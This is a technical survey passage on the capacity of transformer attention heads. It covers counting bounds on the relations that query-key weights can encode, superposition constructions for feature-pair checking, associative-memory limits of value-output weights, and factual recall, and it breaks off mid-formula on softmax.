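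The number of relations a single head can encode is limited even without any assumption about precision or margins. The score of each pair is a quadratic polynomial in the weights, and a theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many combinations of positive and negative values a set of polynomials can produce. For one GPT-2 head and 10,000 items, the theorem implies that each weight contributes at most about 14.4 bits, however many digits it has. The head could then encode at most about 128,000 arbitrary relations, or 1.3 per weight. Limited precision lowers this limit by a factor of up to 20 in this example.

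### Which sets of relations the bound covers

By this bound, a layer cannot recover every graph with more than a certain number of relations. Even just above that limit, it can recover hardly any, because the number of possible graphs grows so fast with the number of relations. With 6,500 relations among 10,000 items, only 100 above the limit for one-bit weights, a head could encode fewer than one in 2^1,400 of the possible graphs, so it almost certainly could not encode one chosen at random.

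A head can encode more relations than the bound if the set has a short description. Suppose 20 of the items are pronouns, 5,000 are names, and every pronoun should attend to every name. If "pronoun" and "name" are features of the item vectors, a head can encode all 100,000 relations with one feature pair, using a single head dimension. Large sets of relations that share a linear map can also exceed the bound. A head might encode many times more than 6,400 relations without contradicting the counting argument, because such sets make up a tiny share of all graphs.

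Even a mild restriction changes the figure. If each of m items has exactly one arrow out and one arrow in, there are about m! possible graphs, and specifying one takes about log₂(m!) bits. At one bit per weight, a single head can then encode at most about 8,500 relations among 8,500 items.

Trained models can use such structure. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to memorise made-up facts, some of which followed from others. In one dataset the relations were symmetric, like "is married to", and in another, two facts could together imply a third. The models needed less capacity for these facts than for random ones. The transformer layers included MLPs, and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each item at the start of the network) were also trained, so the experiment doesn't measure the query and key weights separately.

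The bound also assumes that the item vectors stay the same while the weights change to suit each graph. Adler writes that it still applies when the vectors are learned. This is correct if the model learns them once and uses them for every graph. If training can fit them to one particular graph, the bound does not apply, because the vectors can store the relations themselves, as they do in the construction by Likhosherstov and colleagues. For 10,000 items, the vectors have 7.68 million entries in total, 78 times the number of query and key weights in the head.

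*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can find solutions of this type. The researchers trained one-layer models on facts about a set of subjects, and much of the information ended up in the subjects' vectors. When they gave the subjects suitable new vectors and left the trained MLP unchanged, the model recalled an entirely new set of facts. They also prove that the number of attention and MLP parameters needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The total number of parameters stays similar to that of other designs, because the information has moved into the embeddings. A model can therefore use more relations than a head's weights can encode, since embeddings and earlier layers can supply some of the information.

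Another condition is that the layer must make no errors. Suppose it must still find every true relation but may wrongly report one in a hundred unrelated pairs. One setting of the weights is acceptable for many different graphs, so each relation needs only about log₂(100) = 6.6 bits. The limit for one-bit weights rises from 6,400 relations to about 14,800. Whether this error rate is tolerable depends on context length. With 16 items, each item has 15 possible partners and would have about a 14% chance of at least one false match. With 1,000 items, each would have about ten false matches on average.

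The bound is an upper limit, and a layer may fall well short of it. Adler's constructions with many narrow heads come within a constant factor of the bound for a wide range of sparse graphs, with an additional logarithmic factor when the heads use softmax. They do not show that a single head can hold 6,400 arbitrary relations.

### Memorising whole sequences

Other theorems on the capacity of attention concern a different task. The model receives a fixed collection of sequences, each with an arbitrary label, and must produce the correct label for every one. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that one attention layer with H heads can memorise at least

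H · (min(n, d_head) − 1) + 1

sequences of n tokens. Their theorem requires n to be smaller than the model width and the token vectors within each sequence to be linearly independent. The vectors that supply the queries, one from each sequence, must also be linearly independent whenever one picks any n of them.

For 12 heads of dimension 64 in a model of width 768, with sequences of 64 to 767 tokens, the formula gives 757 sequences. For a single head it gives 64, the same as the naive count. But these figures are guaranteed minimums, whereas Adler's bound is a maximum. The labels can also be any real numbers, so each can hold far more information than an arrow that is either present or absent. In the proof, each additional head handles up to 63 new sequences, and a sharply peaked softmax keeps that head from changing the results for the other sequences.

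The scaling depends on what the labels are and which parts of the transformer can be used. Kajitsuka and Sato's construction needs only about √N parameters to label N sequences because it includes deep MLPs and very precise weights. Its single attention layer only averages the tokens, and the MLPs turn the average into a label. They also prove that no transformer can do this with substantially fewer parameters, whatever their precision. If each of the n tokens in every sequence has its own label, the number of parameters rises to about √(nN). *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) considers models that must reproduce a full probability distribution over the next token for each distinct context. According to Kajitsuka and Sato's summary, the number of parameters must then grow in proportion to the number of contexts times the vocabulary size.

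Adler knows of no efficient way to convert results on memorising sequences into results on Relational Graph Recognition, or the reverse. In Relational Graph Recognition, a layer must be correct in every possible context, and 10,000 items give about 5 × 10⁵⁰ contexts of 16 items. A few thousand stored relations determine all the answers, so the layer does not have to memorise each one separately, which would be impossible. In the sequence task, the label of one sequence need not be related to the label of another, even if the two sequences differ by one token.

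## How one head tests more feature pairs than it has dimensions

The counting bound allows a GPT-2 head to encode thousands of arbitrary relations, while the naive count gives 64. But the bound doesn't provide weights that encode that many. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) constructs query and key weights that far exceed the naive count, and estimates the resulting errors.

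Their task, feature-pair checking, starts from a list of wanted feature pairs, such as "if the query token is a first name, the key token should be a surname" or "if the query token is a type of pet, the key token should be a type of furniture". For any two tokens, the head's score should equal the number of wanted pairs present, which is usually zero. A feature is either present at strength 1 or absent, and each token has only a few features. The head may make small errors, as long as a threshold of one half still separates scores that should be 0 from scores that should be 1. The task is similar to Adler's, except that a token can have several features at once instead of being a single item.

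### The exact case

Let a be the direction of a query feature and b the direction of its partner at the key, both of length 1. The matrix abᵀ has rank 1 and gives a query token x and a key token y the score (a · x)(b · y). If all feature directions are orthogonal, this is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. To test P pairs, the head adds up one such term for each:

W_QK = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … + a_P b_Pᵀ

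The score is then exactly the number of wanted pairs present. Each term adds 1 to the rank if its features appear in no other pair, so the naive count for a head of dimension 64 is 64 terms.

Terms can merge when pairs share a feature. If the query feature a₁ goes with both b₁ and b₂, the two terms add up to a₁(b₁ + b₂)ᵀ, which still has rank 1. A head of dimension 64 can therefore test any list with at most 64 different query features, however many key features each goes with. With 768 orthogonal key features, such a list can have up to 49,152 pairs, and the head tests all of them without error. The naive count limits the number of terms, and it limits the number of pairs only when they have no features in common.

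A head that tests more pairs than this will have some error in its scores. The smallest example is three separate pairs in a head of dimension 2. Suppose W_Q maps the three query features to three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and W_K maps each key feature to the same arrow as its partner. A wanted pair then scores 1, and any other combination of a query feature and a key feature scores −0.5. These scores aren't exact, but the threshold still separates the wanted pairs from the other combinations.

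Adler applies the same idea to many items at once, in the special case where each item has its own coordinate in the residual stream. Suppose there are 768 items, each of which should attend to exactly one other. Each item gets a random signature of 64 entries, each +1 or -1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it should attend to. Identical signatures have a dot product of 64, while unrelated ones typically have one of only about 8 in magnitude, because the random signs largely cancel. One head can therefore test 768 pairs, twelve times the naive count. With a threshold of 32, the head wrongly accepts only a few in 100,000 unwanted combinations. Removing these errors too requires the head dimension to grow with the logarithm of the number of items.

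### Arbitrary pairs in superposition

In a trained model, features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Vaintrob and colleagues assume that the features' directions are random. They sum one term for each wanted pair, as in the exact case, and then use a random projection to reduce the sum's rank to the head dimension.

For the GPT-2 head, let S be a 64 × 768 matrix whose rows are random orthogonal directions of length 1. Multiplying a vector by S keeps on average 64/768, or one twelfth, of its squared length. Their construction is equivalent to these weights:

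W_Q = S

W_K = 12 × [(S a₁)b₁ᵀ + (S a₂)b₂ᵀ + … + (S a_P)b_Pᵀ]

The query is a compressed copy of the token's vector. The key for a token with the feature b₁ is a compressed copy of a₁, the query feature paired with b₁. If a key feature belongs to three wanted pairs, its key is the sum of three such copies. The factor of 12 makes up for the length lost in compression, so wanted pairs score 1 on average. Individual scores vary by about 0.17 around this average, but rescaling each term separately would correct that. The list of wanted pairs affects only W_K, which has 49,152 entries.

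Every pair on the list contributes to every score, even when its features are absent. The table shows the typical size of one pair's contribution.

| Features present | Typical contribution | For the GPT-2 head |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the query feature | 1/√d_model | 0.036 |
| Only the key feature | 1/√d_head | 0.125 |
| Neither | 1/√(d_model · d_head) | 0.0045 |

These sizes follow from the typical overlap of random directions. The key-side reading happens in 768 dimensions, where an absent feature causes an error of about 0.036. The query-side reading happens after compression to 64 dimensions, where the error is about 0.125. When both features are absent, the two errors multiply.

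A contribution of 0.0045 is harmless alone, but a long list produces many of them. If their signs are random, P contributions add up to

noise ≈ √(P / (d_model · d_head))

For 1,000 pairs the noise is √(1,000/49,152), or 0.14, and for 5,000 pairs it is 0.32. If all the errors had the same sign, the errors from 1,000 pairs would add up to 4.5. The noise reaches 1, the size of the signal, at 49,152 pairs, which is one pair for each entry of W_K. This is why Vaintrob and colleagues put the limit at about one pair per parameter, up to logarithmic factors.

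They note that several of their constructions have the same limit, and they ask whether a deeper result explains it. For arbitrary pairs, the counting bound explains it, since each pair takes up a certain number of bits.

The construction keeps the noise low by compressing only the query side. Adler's single-head template puts sums over all the items into both the query and the key weights, and its head dimension must grow with the square of the number of items. In this construction, the head dimension only has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor.

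### How many pairs survive a demand for accuracy

The logarithm and the constants make a large difference at realistic sizes. The next table shows how often the noise exceeds one half when each token has one feature and neither feature is on the list, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

| Wanted pairs | Noise | False matches per million combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 445 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
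| 1,000 | 0.14 | 230 |
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 58,000 |
| 49,152 | 1.0 | 309,000 |

A head can avoid false matches in N such combinations if the number of pairs stays below d_model · d_head / (8 ln N). For a million combinations, about the number of attention scores in a full-length GPT-2 text, this gives 445 pairs. Requiring no errors therefore lowers the count by a factor of 110, but 445 is still seven times the naive count. Specifying 445 pairs among 10,000 query features and 10,000 key features takes about 8,500 bits, or 9% of the head's bit budget at one bit per weight.

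Combinations that include a wanted key feature are harder to get right. That feature causes an error of 0.125, which depends only on the head dimension, so shortening the list doesn't reduce it. With 445 pairs on the list, the total error for such a combination is about 0.16, and about one in 1,400 is a false match. A key feature that belongs to r wanted pairs causes an error of √(r/64), so no key feature can belong to close to 64 pairs. This limit is rarely a problem for a random list over many features. With 5,000 pairs and 10,000 key features, the average key feature belongs to half a pair.

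Having several features in each token adds more noise. With s features in the query token and t in the key token, the noise grows by a factor of √(s · t). For a list of 1,000 pairs, four features in each token raise the noise to 0.57. With sixteen in each, only about four pairs would fit on the list before the noise passed 0.14, so the random projection would do worse than the naive count.

In that situation, the head would do better without the projection. The plain sum of 64 terms already has rank 64, and with sixteen features in each token its noise is only 0.17. For longer lists, the full sum can be compressed by keeping the 64 largest terms of its singular value decomposition instead of projecting it at random. In the GPT-2 head, this cuts the noise by a factor of about 1.8, which allows about three times as many pairs. Vaintrob and colleagues also expected a gain of only a constant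 factor, though they could not prove it.

They warn that their bounds have poor constants. In their rough calculations and experiments, interference was high in models a few hundred neurons wide. They believe trained networks may learn similar methods with much better constants, but consider it possible that real models use nothing like these constructions. The constructions also require each feature to be either present or absent, and they leave features with varying strengths as an open problem.

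### Groups of features

A head can test many more pairs when they come in groups. Suppose every one of 14 query features should go with every one of 14 key features. A single term can test all 196 pairs:

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₄)(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₄)ᵀ

If a token has any one of the 14 features, the reading on its side is about 1. The model doesn't need a separate feature for belonging to the group.

When neither token has a feature from the group, the term contributes an error of about 14/768, or 0.018. A head of dimension 64 has room for 64 such groups, and their errors add up to about 0.15. This is nearly the same noise as for 1,000 arbitrary pairs, but the head tests 12,544 pairs. The sum of the 64 terms has rank 64, so the head doesn't need a random projection.

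For groups of n query features and n key features, the noise from d_head groups is √d_head · n/d_model. It reaches 1, the size of the signal, when n is d_model/√d_head, or 96 for the GPT-2 head. Each group then has 96² = 9,216 pairs, and the 64 groups together have 589,824. In general the total is d_model², the number of entries in the full QK matrix. A usable head would need smaller groups to reduce the noise, as in the example with 14.

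Larger groups also increase the error when only one of the two tokens has a feature from the group. For a group of size n, this error is about √(n/768), which is 0.14 for groups of 14 and 0.35 for groups of 96. It limits the size of lopsided groups, in which a single key feature is paired with many query features. Such a group can have up to about 768 query features, so 64 such groups could involve about 49,000 features.

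A list of 589,824 pairs is far longer than the 6,400 relations that the counting bound allows at one bit per weight. The bound still holds because this list, like the earlier list of pronouns and names, has a short description. Specifying 64 groups, each with 96 of 10,000 query features and 96 of 10,000 key features, takes about 99,000 bits, close to the 98,304 bits that the query and key weights hold at one bit each. An arbitrary list of the same length would take about 5.2 million bits.

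Testing pairs in groups saves terms but makes the head less flexible. If one of the 9,216 pairs in a group is unwanted, the head needs another term to cancel it, and a group with many exceptions needs no fewer terms than an arbitrary list of pairs.

### Pairs that share a linear map

The number of pairs can grow much further if a single linear map turns every query feature into its partner. Let M be a rotation of the residual stream such that b = Ma for every wanted pair. The head can compare the compressed vectors SMx and Sy, again multiplying the result by 12. A wanted pair scores 1 on average, and any other combination of two features typically has a score of about 0.125 in magnitude. This error doesn't depend on the number of pairs, because the head applies one map to all features instead of adding a separate term for each pair. Vaintrob and colleagues give the error as 1/√d_model, or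 0.036, but this is correct only for the full matrix M, before the projection to the head's 64 dimensions.

The limit is then the number of feature directions that remain distinguishable after compression, which can grow exponentially with the head dimension. The bound on random overlaps from the first section guarantees that 55 directions fit in 64 dimensions with no overlap above one half. It guarantees nearly 3,000 in 128 dimensions and about 9 million in 256. These figures are cautious. If the correct key only has to score highest, 64 dimensions are enough for at least 1,000 keys, as the earlier example with random keys showed.

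Vaintrob and colleagues illustrate the idea with famous women and their husbands. If one rotation took each woman's feature to her husband's, a head could attend from any of the women to mentions of her husband. They say this is probably false for those features in real models, but they point to earlier research that found similar linear relations, for example between athletes and their sports.

Induction heads are a more realistic example. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head in an earlier layer first copies each token's features into a different part of the next token's residual stream vector. The induction head then needs only one map, which matches the current token's features with those copies and works for every token in the vocabulary.

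The simplest linear map is the identity, which pairs each feature with itself. A head with this map is a copy-checking head, which attends to tokens that resemble the current one. It handles several features per token better than a head that tests single pairs. Two tokens with the same sixteen features score about 16, while two tokens with sixteen unrelated features each typically score about 2 in magnitude. Both the signal and the noise are 16 times larger than with one feature per token.

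Vaintrob and colleagues suggest that such a head could develop from memorised pairs. Suppose training adds a term ffᵀ to the QK matrix whenever matching a feature f with itself would help. If the features are orthogonal, 64 of these terms add up to the identity on a 64-dimensional space. The head can then match any vector in that space with itself, including combinations of features it never encountered in training.

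In superposition, the change from memorising to generalising is gradual. Once the sum contains m features, each of them adds a small amount to the score of a new feature matched with itself. This amount is the square of their overlap, so it is always positive, and it averages 1/768. The new feature therefore scores about m/768, and a stored feature scores 1 more.

| Stored features | Score of a stored feature with itself | Score of a new feature with itself |
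|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 768 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7,680 | 11 | 10 |

With 77 stored features, the head has a list of separate matches. With 7,680, it recognises a new feature almost as well as a stored one, because the matrix is close to ten times the identity. The overlaps between features, which cause noise in an arbitrary list, here add up to a general rule that also works for features that weren't stored. Compressing this matrix to rank 64 gives the copy-checking head described above. Vaintrob and colleagues suggest that training may produce such heads this way, but they do not report training one to test it.

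Lists of this kind do not break the counting bound either. Specifying an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of 10,000 query features with 10,000 key features takes about 118,000 bits, but the identity is only one such pairing. A head with a linear map also relies on how the feature directions are arranged. If two wives in the example exchanged husbands, the old map would give the wrong answer for both couples, and the model would have to move their features or add separate terms for the exceptions.

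### The decomposition objection

Vaintrob and colleagues consider an objection to their own account. The singular value decomposition reproduces all of the head's scores exactly with at most 64 terms. One could therefore say that the head performs 64 tests, without superposition, and that a list of 1,000 feature pairs is a needlessly complicated description of the same matrix.

They reply that the 64 readings have no simple meaning in terms of features. In the example with three pairs in two dimensions, suppose the three query features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃. In one valid decomposition, the first term reads x₁ − x₂ and the second reads x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, each up to a constant factor, and the key side has the same form. Neither reading corresponds to a condition that the head tests. Both terms also have the same weight, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally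 well and the decomposition isn't unique. Listing the three wanted pairs makes it much clearer when the head attends.

Both descriptions give the same scores for every input, so which one to use depends on whether the goal is to count independent products or the feature pairs that a threshold can pick out.

The decomposition is more useful for a trained head when its singular vectors match features. Franco and colleagues found this match in their toy models, where the features and the singular vectors both moved during training until they lined up. In a language model, many heads and MLPs read the same features, so the features are probably less free to line up with any one head.

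Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, give a reason to expect a match. Among all rank-1 matrices of a given size, the one that gives the highest score to a pair of vectors is their outer product. They also suggest that a head could handle more concepts than its rank by using a small subset of its singular vectors for each. There are 41,664 ways to choose three directions out of 64, though many of these overlap and would interfere. On this view, the terms of the decomposition are meaningful and the head still tests more than 64 conditions. They add that some heads don't fit this picture, such as copy-checking heads, which detect identical tokens.

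*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also uses singular vectors. It treats each pair as a lock and key that together determine whether information passes between two tokens, and it uses the pairs with the largest singular values to label heads automatically. This approach is most informative when a few pairs dominate. It would work poorly on a head built by random projection, where each singular vector mixes many features.

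A different approach is to expand the score in terms of the features themselves. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Leaving out constant offsets,

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token, zⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token, and sᵢⱼ is the score that these two features would produce alone at strength 1. With 10,000 features, the table of sᵢⱼ has 100 million entries for each head. In the random-projection construction, the wanted pairs have entries near 1 and the rest are noise.

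Lee and colleagues computed such a table for their trained heads, using the coordinates of the hidden codes as features. In the heads with too few dimensions, superposition appeared as off-diagonal entries, which pair a coordinate with one other than its counterpart. They leave open how often this happens in real language models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a small language model into rank-1 parts, which can outnumber the rank of the matrix. The parts are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any one token. The QK matrix of a head then becomes a sum over all combinations of a query part and a key part.

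In the second of the model's four layers, the method found only 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use across six heads of dimension 128, although it could have found more parts than dimensions. If these parts were complete, each head's scores would have rank at most 15. A head could still give each of the 720 query-key combinations its own strength, because any table with 15 rows has rank at most 15. As in the exact case, a head can test many more pairs than the naive count suggests, without superposition, when the pairs share features.

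The true number of parts may be higher. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts their method marked as important for each token, the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.71 to 2.94, so those parts do not account for everything the model does. They also saw signs that some parts contributed to two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

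## How many facts the value and output weights can store

A head's value and output (OV) weights can store pairs such as "France" and "Paris", so that attending to the first makes the model more likely to predict the second. Researchers call a matrix that stores pairs this way an associative memory.

### A sum of products

Let e be the direction of an input token and u the direction that makes its answer more likely, both of length 1. The matrix ueᵀ has rank 1 and turns e into u. To store N pairs, one can add up a term for each:

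W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

For the input e₁, this matrix returns u₁(e₁ · e₁) + u₂(e₂ · e₁) + … + u_N(e_N · e₁). If the inputs are orthogonal, every term except the first is zero and the output is exactly u₁. A 768-dimensional space can hold 768 orthogonal inputs, so the matrix can store 768 pairs exactly. It can't store more arbitrary pairs exactly, because any further input is a weighted sum of the first 768, and a linear map must return the same weighted sum of their outputs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) likewise concludes that a memory that must return the stored vector itself can't hold many more pairs than the keys have dimensions.

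A language model only has to give the right token the highest score, so the matrix doesn't have to return the exact vector. Suppose a full-rank matrix of width d = 768 stores N = 10,000 pairs with random directions. For any one input, the other 9,999 pairs add an error about 3.6 times as long as the correct vector. But this error has no preferred direction, so it changes the score of any one answer by only about √N/d, or 0.13. The correct answer scores about 1, while the highest of the 9,999 wrong ones typically scores about 0.5. The matrix therefore gets all but a handful of the pairs right, although it returns none of the stored vectors accurately.

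Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that this sum recovers all N pairs if d² exceeds N by a factor that is a power of log N. The number of pairs can therefore be close to the number of weights. About log d bits of precision per weight are enough. When they trained such matrices and looked for the largest N with at least 99% accuracy, N log N grew in proportion to d².

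Their theorem requires a different answer for each input. If 10,000 tokens shared only two possible answers, the prediction would depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. This difference is a linear function of the input with 768 adjustable numbers. By a classical result on linear classifiers, such a function can fit arbitrary labels for only about 1,536 random inputs. A linear memory can therefore store fewer yes-or-no facts than facts with thousands of possible answers, even though each yes-or-no fact contains less information.

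### The exact limit

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit for random directions and full-rank matrices. When n and d are large, a matrix that recovers all n pairs exists if d² is above 2n ln(n), but not if d² is below it. For width d = 768, the limit is about 28,700 pairs.

The logarithm arises because the correct answer must outscore every wrong answer. If each wrong score has a typical size of √n/d, the highest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times larger. Setting this highest score equal to 1, the score of the correct answer, gives d² = 2n ln(n).

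The simple sum of products needs d² to be about 8n ln(n), so it stores only about 8,200 pairs. Its correct scores also vary around 1, and the lowest must beat the highest wrong score. Barnfield and colleagues reach the better limit by reserving a small share of the dimensions to correct the few pairs that the sum gets wrong. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) found in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* that trained matrices have a similar advantage over the sum. Training raises every correct score just above the level of the highest wrong scores and leaves the wrong scores as spread out as before.

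The limit may be higher at realistic sizes, because the formula becomes accurate only slowly as d grows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that fits their simulations and would raise the estimated limit from 28,700 to about 41,600.

A matrix can also store more facts if the correct answer only has to rank near the top, which is enough when later layers can choose among several candidates. Barnfield and colleagues show that the logarithm then disappears from the count. By their formula, a matrix of width 768 can place the correct answer in the top 1% for nearly all of about 73,000 pairs.

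### What rank 64 changes

The OV matrix of a GPT-2 head has rank 64, so it can return at most 64 arbitrary answer vectors exactly. If the answer is instead chosen by highest score, Nichani and colleagues prove that limiting the rank to d_head reduces the number of pairs the matrix can store from about d² to about d · d_head, up to logarithmic factors. They construct the low-rank matrix by multiplying the sum of products by a random matrix of rank d_head, much like the random projection of query-key weights.

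Suppose the head must link each of 10,000 tokens to a different, unrelated answer. With the random projection, the typical error in a score is about √(10,000/(64 × 768)), or 0.45. The highest-scoring wrong answer usually scores above the correct one, so the head gets about 5% of the tokens right. With 1,000 tokens, it would get about 98% right.

Better weights can store many more pairs. Giorlandino and colleagues give the limit for any rank that is a fixed fraction of the width. With n pairs and width d, n ln(n)/d² can reach 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. For rank 64 and width 768, their formula gives 0.135, or about 8,700 pairs. The head can store almost a third as many pairs as a full-rank matrix with only a twelfth of the rank, because the largest twelfth of the singular values contributes 27% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

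The list of 10,000 unrelated answers is therefore close to the limit. A trained head might store it, since the matrices in their experiments stored more than the formula predicts, but the lowest rank they tested was a quarter of the width. They proved the upper limit for reduced rank only for a simplified problem, in which each input has its own separate set of wrong answers, though this problem and the original were equally hard in their experiments.

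Storing 8,700 one-to-one pairs takes about 101,000 bits, slightly more than one bit for each of the head's 98,304 value and output weights. The counting argument for query and key weights, which assumed one bit per weight, gave nearly the same number of one-to-one relations, about 8,500.

Copying is much easier than storing unrelated answers. Suppose each of the 10,000 tokens should raise its own probability, and its input and output directions are identical. One random projection then works for all tokens, as in a copy-checking head. A token's own score is about 1, give or take 0.17, and the highest wrong score is typically about 0.5. When a token's own score is low, the wrong scores are lower too, so the expected number of mistakes across all the tokens is below 0.01. A head of rank 64 can therefore copy any of the 10,000 tokens, although its output for each contains only 64 independent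 numbers.

### Facts with a subject and a relation

Most facts depend on more than one input token. "France" alone doesn't determine whether the answer should be "Paris" or "euro". Nichani and colleagues study a task in which each prompt contains one subject, one relation and many irrelevant tokens, followed by a token that marks the end. The model must produce the right answer for that subject and relation. With S subjects and R relations, the model must store S × R facts. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers.

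They construct a single attention layer that solves the task without an MLP. Each head is responsible for a group of subjects or a group of relations. From the end token, it attends to a member of its group if one is present, and otherwise to the end token itself, for which it writes nothing. A subject head that finds "France" writes the sum of all answers about France. A relation head that finds "capital" writes the sum of all capitals. The answer that both heads support gets the highest score:

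| Answer | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference changes these scores, but the proof bounds each head's error at 0.2, so the correct answer scores at least 1.6 and every other answer scores at most 1.4.

Up to logarithmic factors, the construction needs a model width at least as large as R and D, and the number of heads times the head dimension must be at least S + R. Each head can handle about d_head different subjects or relations, so halving the head dimension doubles the number of heads needed. The naive count of 64 is therefore a limit on tokens per head, but each of these tokens can have hundreds of answers. This limit arises because unrelated tokens overlap by about 0.125 after compression to 64 dimensions. If k tokens in a group share an answer, that answer gets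 an error of about √(k/64) when the head attends to a different token.

When R is at least D, the smallest layer that meets both requirements has about as many attention weights as there are facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the formal theorem includes the sixth power of a logarithm, which is more than 100,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, so the theorem guarantees nothing for models of ordinary size.

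A second construction stores the facts in the MLP. The heads copy the subject and the relation unchanged, and the nonlinear MLP responds to their combination. The MLP needs about S × R weights, while the attention layer still needs a total key dimension of about S + R to find the two relevant tokens. In GPT-2 small, each layer has about 4.7 million MLP weights and 1.2 million value and output weights, so the MLP has more room for facts.

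Nichani and colleagues' experiments give better evidence about real capacity than the theorems do. They trained one-layer transformers on 32-token prompts and, for each model size, searched for the largest set of facts the model could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters for several numbers of heads and several ratios of attention to MLP weights, and also when subjects greatly outnumbered relations. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, extra attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP, and extra MLP weights could make up for a smaller attention layer, as long as the attention layer did not become too small.

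### What training reaches

Training may not find good weights even when they exist. Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the sum of products, but in their full task the model learns in stages. When subjects greatly outnumber relations, a simplified attention model first learns which answers go with each relation. At this stage, if asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses the same task to study how the optimizer affects this order of learning.

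Long contexts make learning harder. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model that must find one marked token in a sequence and output its partner. With short sequences, three gradient steps achieve nearly the best possible storage from nearly the fewest possible examples. With long sequences, the model needs either more examples or a larger width, which means more weights per stored pair. The exact conditions apply only to this short training procedure, but the researchers saw similar scaling when they trained models for longer.

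All of these counts also assume that the token vectors are fixed and random, but training can store facts in the vectors themselves, as in the models of Ravfogel and colleagues.

### One message per attended token

The number of facts that the OV part stores and the number of feature pairs that the query-key (QK) part tests do not simply multiply. If a head gives the attended tokens y₁, y₂, … the weights a₁, a₂, …, its output is

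a₁W_OV y₁ + a₂W_OV y₂ + …

The query affects only the attention weights, so it can change which tokens the head reads and how strongly, but not what the head copies from a given token. A head that attends to "France" writes the same information whatever the query is. This is also why the head that completed "keep … in mind" had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

In the factual-recall construction, the subject head must write every stored answer about a subject, such as France, because its output doesn't depend on the relation. Adding a relation head singles out the right answer only if different relations have separate sets of possible answers. Suppose a person was born in Paris and lives in London. The subject head raises the scores of both cities, and a head for "born in" raises the scores of all cities, so Paris and London tie.

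Ravfogel and colleagues study this harder case, in which all relations share one set of answers. Their solution without an MLP uses one head per relation, each with a dimension proportional to the logarithm of the number of subjects. Each subject's vector contains a separate block for each relation, and a different head can copy each block. The layer needs more heads because the same subject must produce more messages.

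Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found the same constraint in Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attended mainly to the subject and extracted the same attributes whatever the question. One such head still promoted "basketball" when the question was which country Michael Jordan was from. Other heads attended to the relation and promoted many countries, largely regardless of the subject. The model favored the correct answer because both kinds of head, heads that did both jobs, and MLPs all promoted it.

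This is close to the additive construction, although the heads in Pythia-2.8b probably store less themselves. Earlier research that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that early MLPs add facts about a subject to its residual stream vector before the later heads read it. Chughtai and colleagues also note that the relation sometimes affected how strongly a subject head attended to the subject. The query could therefore weaken an irrelevant message but could not replace it with the right one.

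The constraint matters most when many feature pairs share a key feature. The table compares lists that a GPT-2 head can test using the constructions described earlier. It assumes that the OV part writes a separate message for each key feature.

| List of feature pairs | Pairs | Different messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pairs among 10,000 query and 10,000 key features | 445 | about 435 |
| 64 groups, each with 14 query and 14 key features | 12,544 | 896 |
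| 64 key features, each with its own 768 query features | 49,152 | 64 |

For the arbitrary list, almost every pair can have its own message. In the last row, the head tests 110 times as many pairs but can write only 64 different messages, one for every 768 pairs. The extra pairs make the head more selective about when it attends but don't add to what it can write.

This is enough for many tasks. The head described earlier, which connects pronouns to names, only needs to copy the name, and the copy can be the same for "she" and "her". If the response should depend on the pronoun too, the MLP that follows can combine the copied name with the pronoun's features, which are still in the residual stream.

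## What softmax and earlier layers add

A head computes its scores using only multiplication and addition, but two nonlinear steps extend what it can do. Softmax turns modest differences between scores into large differences in attention. MLPs in earlier layers compute new features, such as "A and B", which the head can test like any other feature.

### From a margin to near-total attention

Suppose a head scores l positions, and after the division by √d_head the correct position beats every wrong one by a margin of at least g. If the correct score is s and the wrong scores are s₂, …, s_l, the correct position gets the weight

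e^s / (e^s + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_l))

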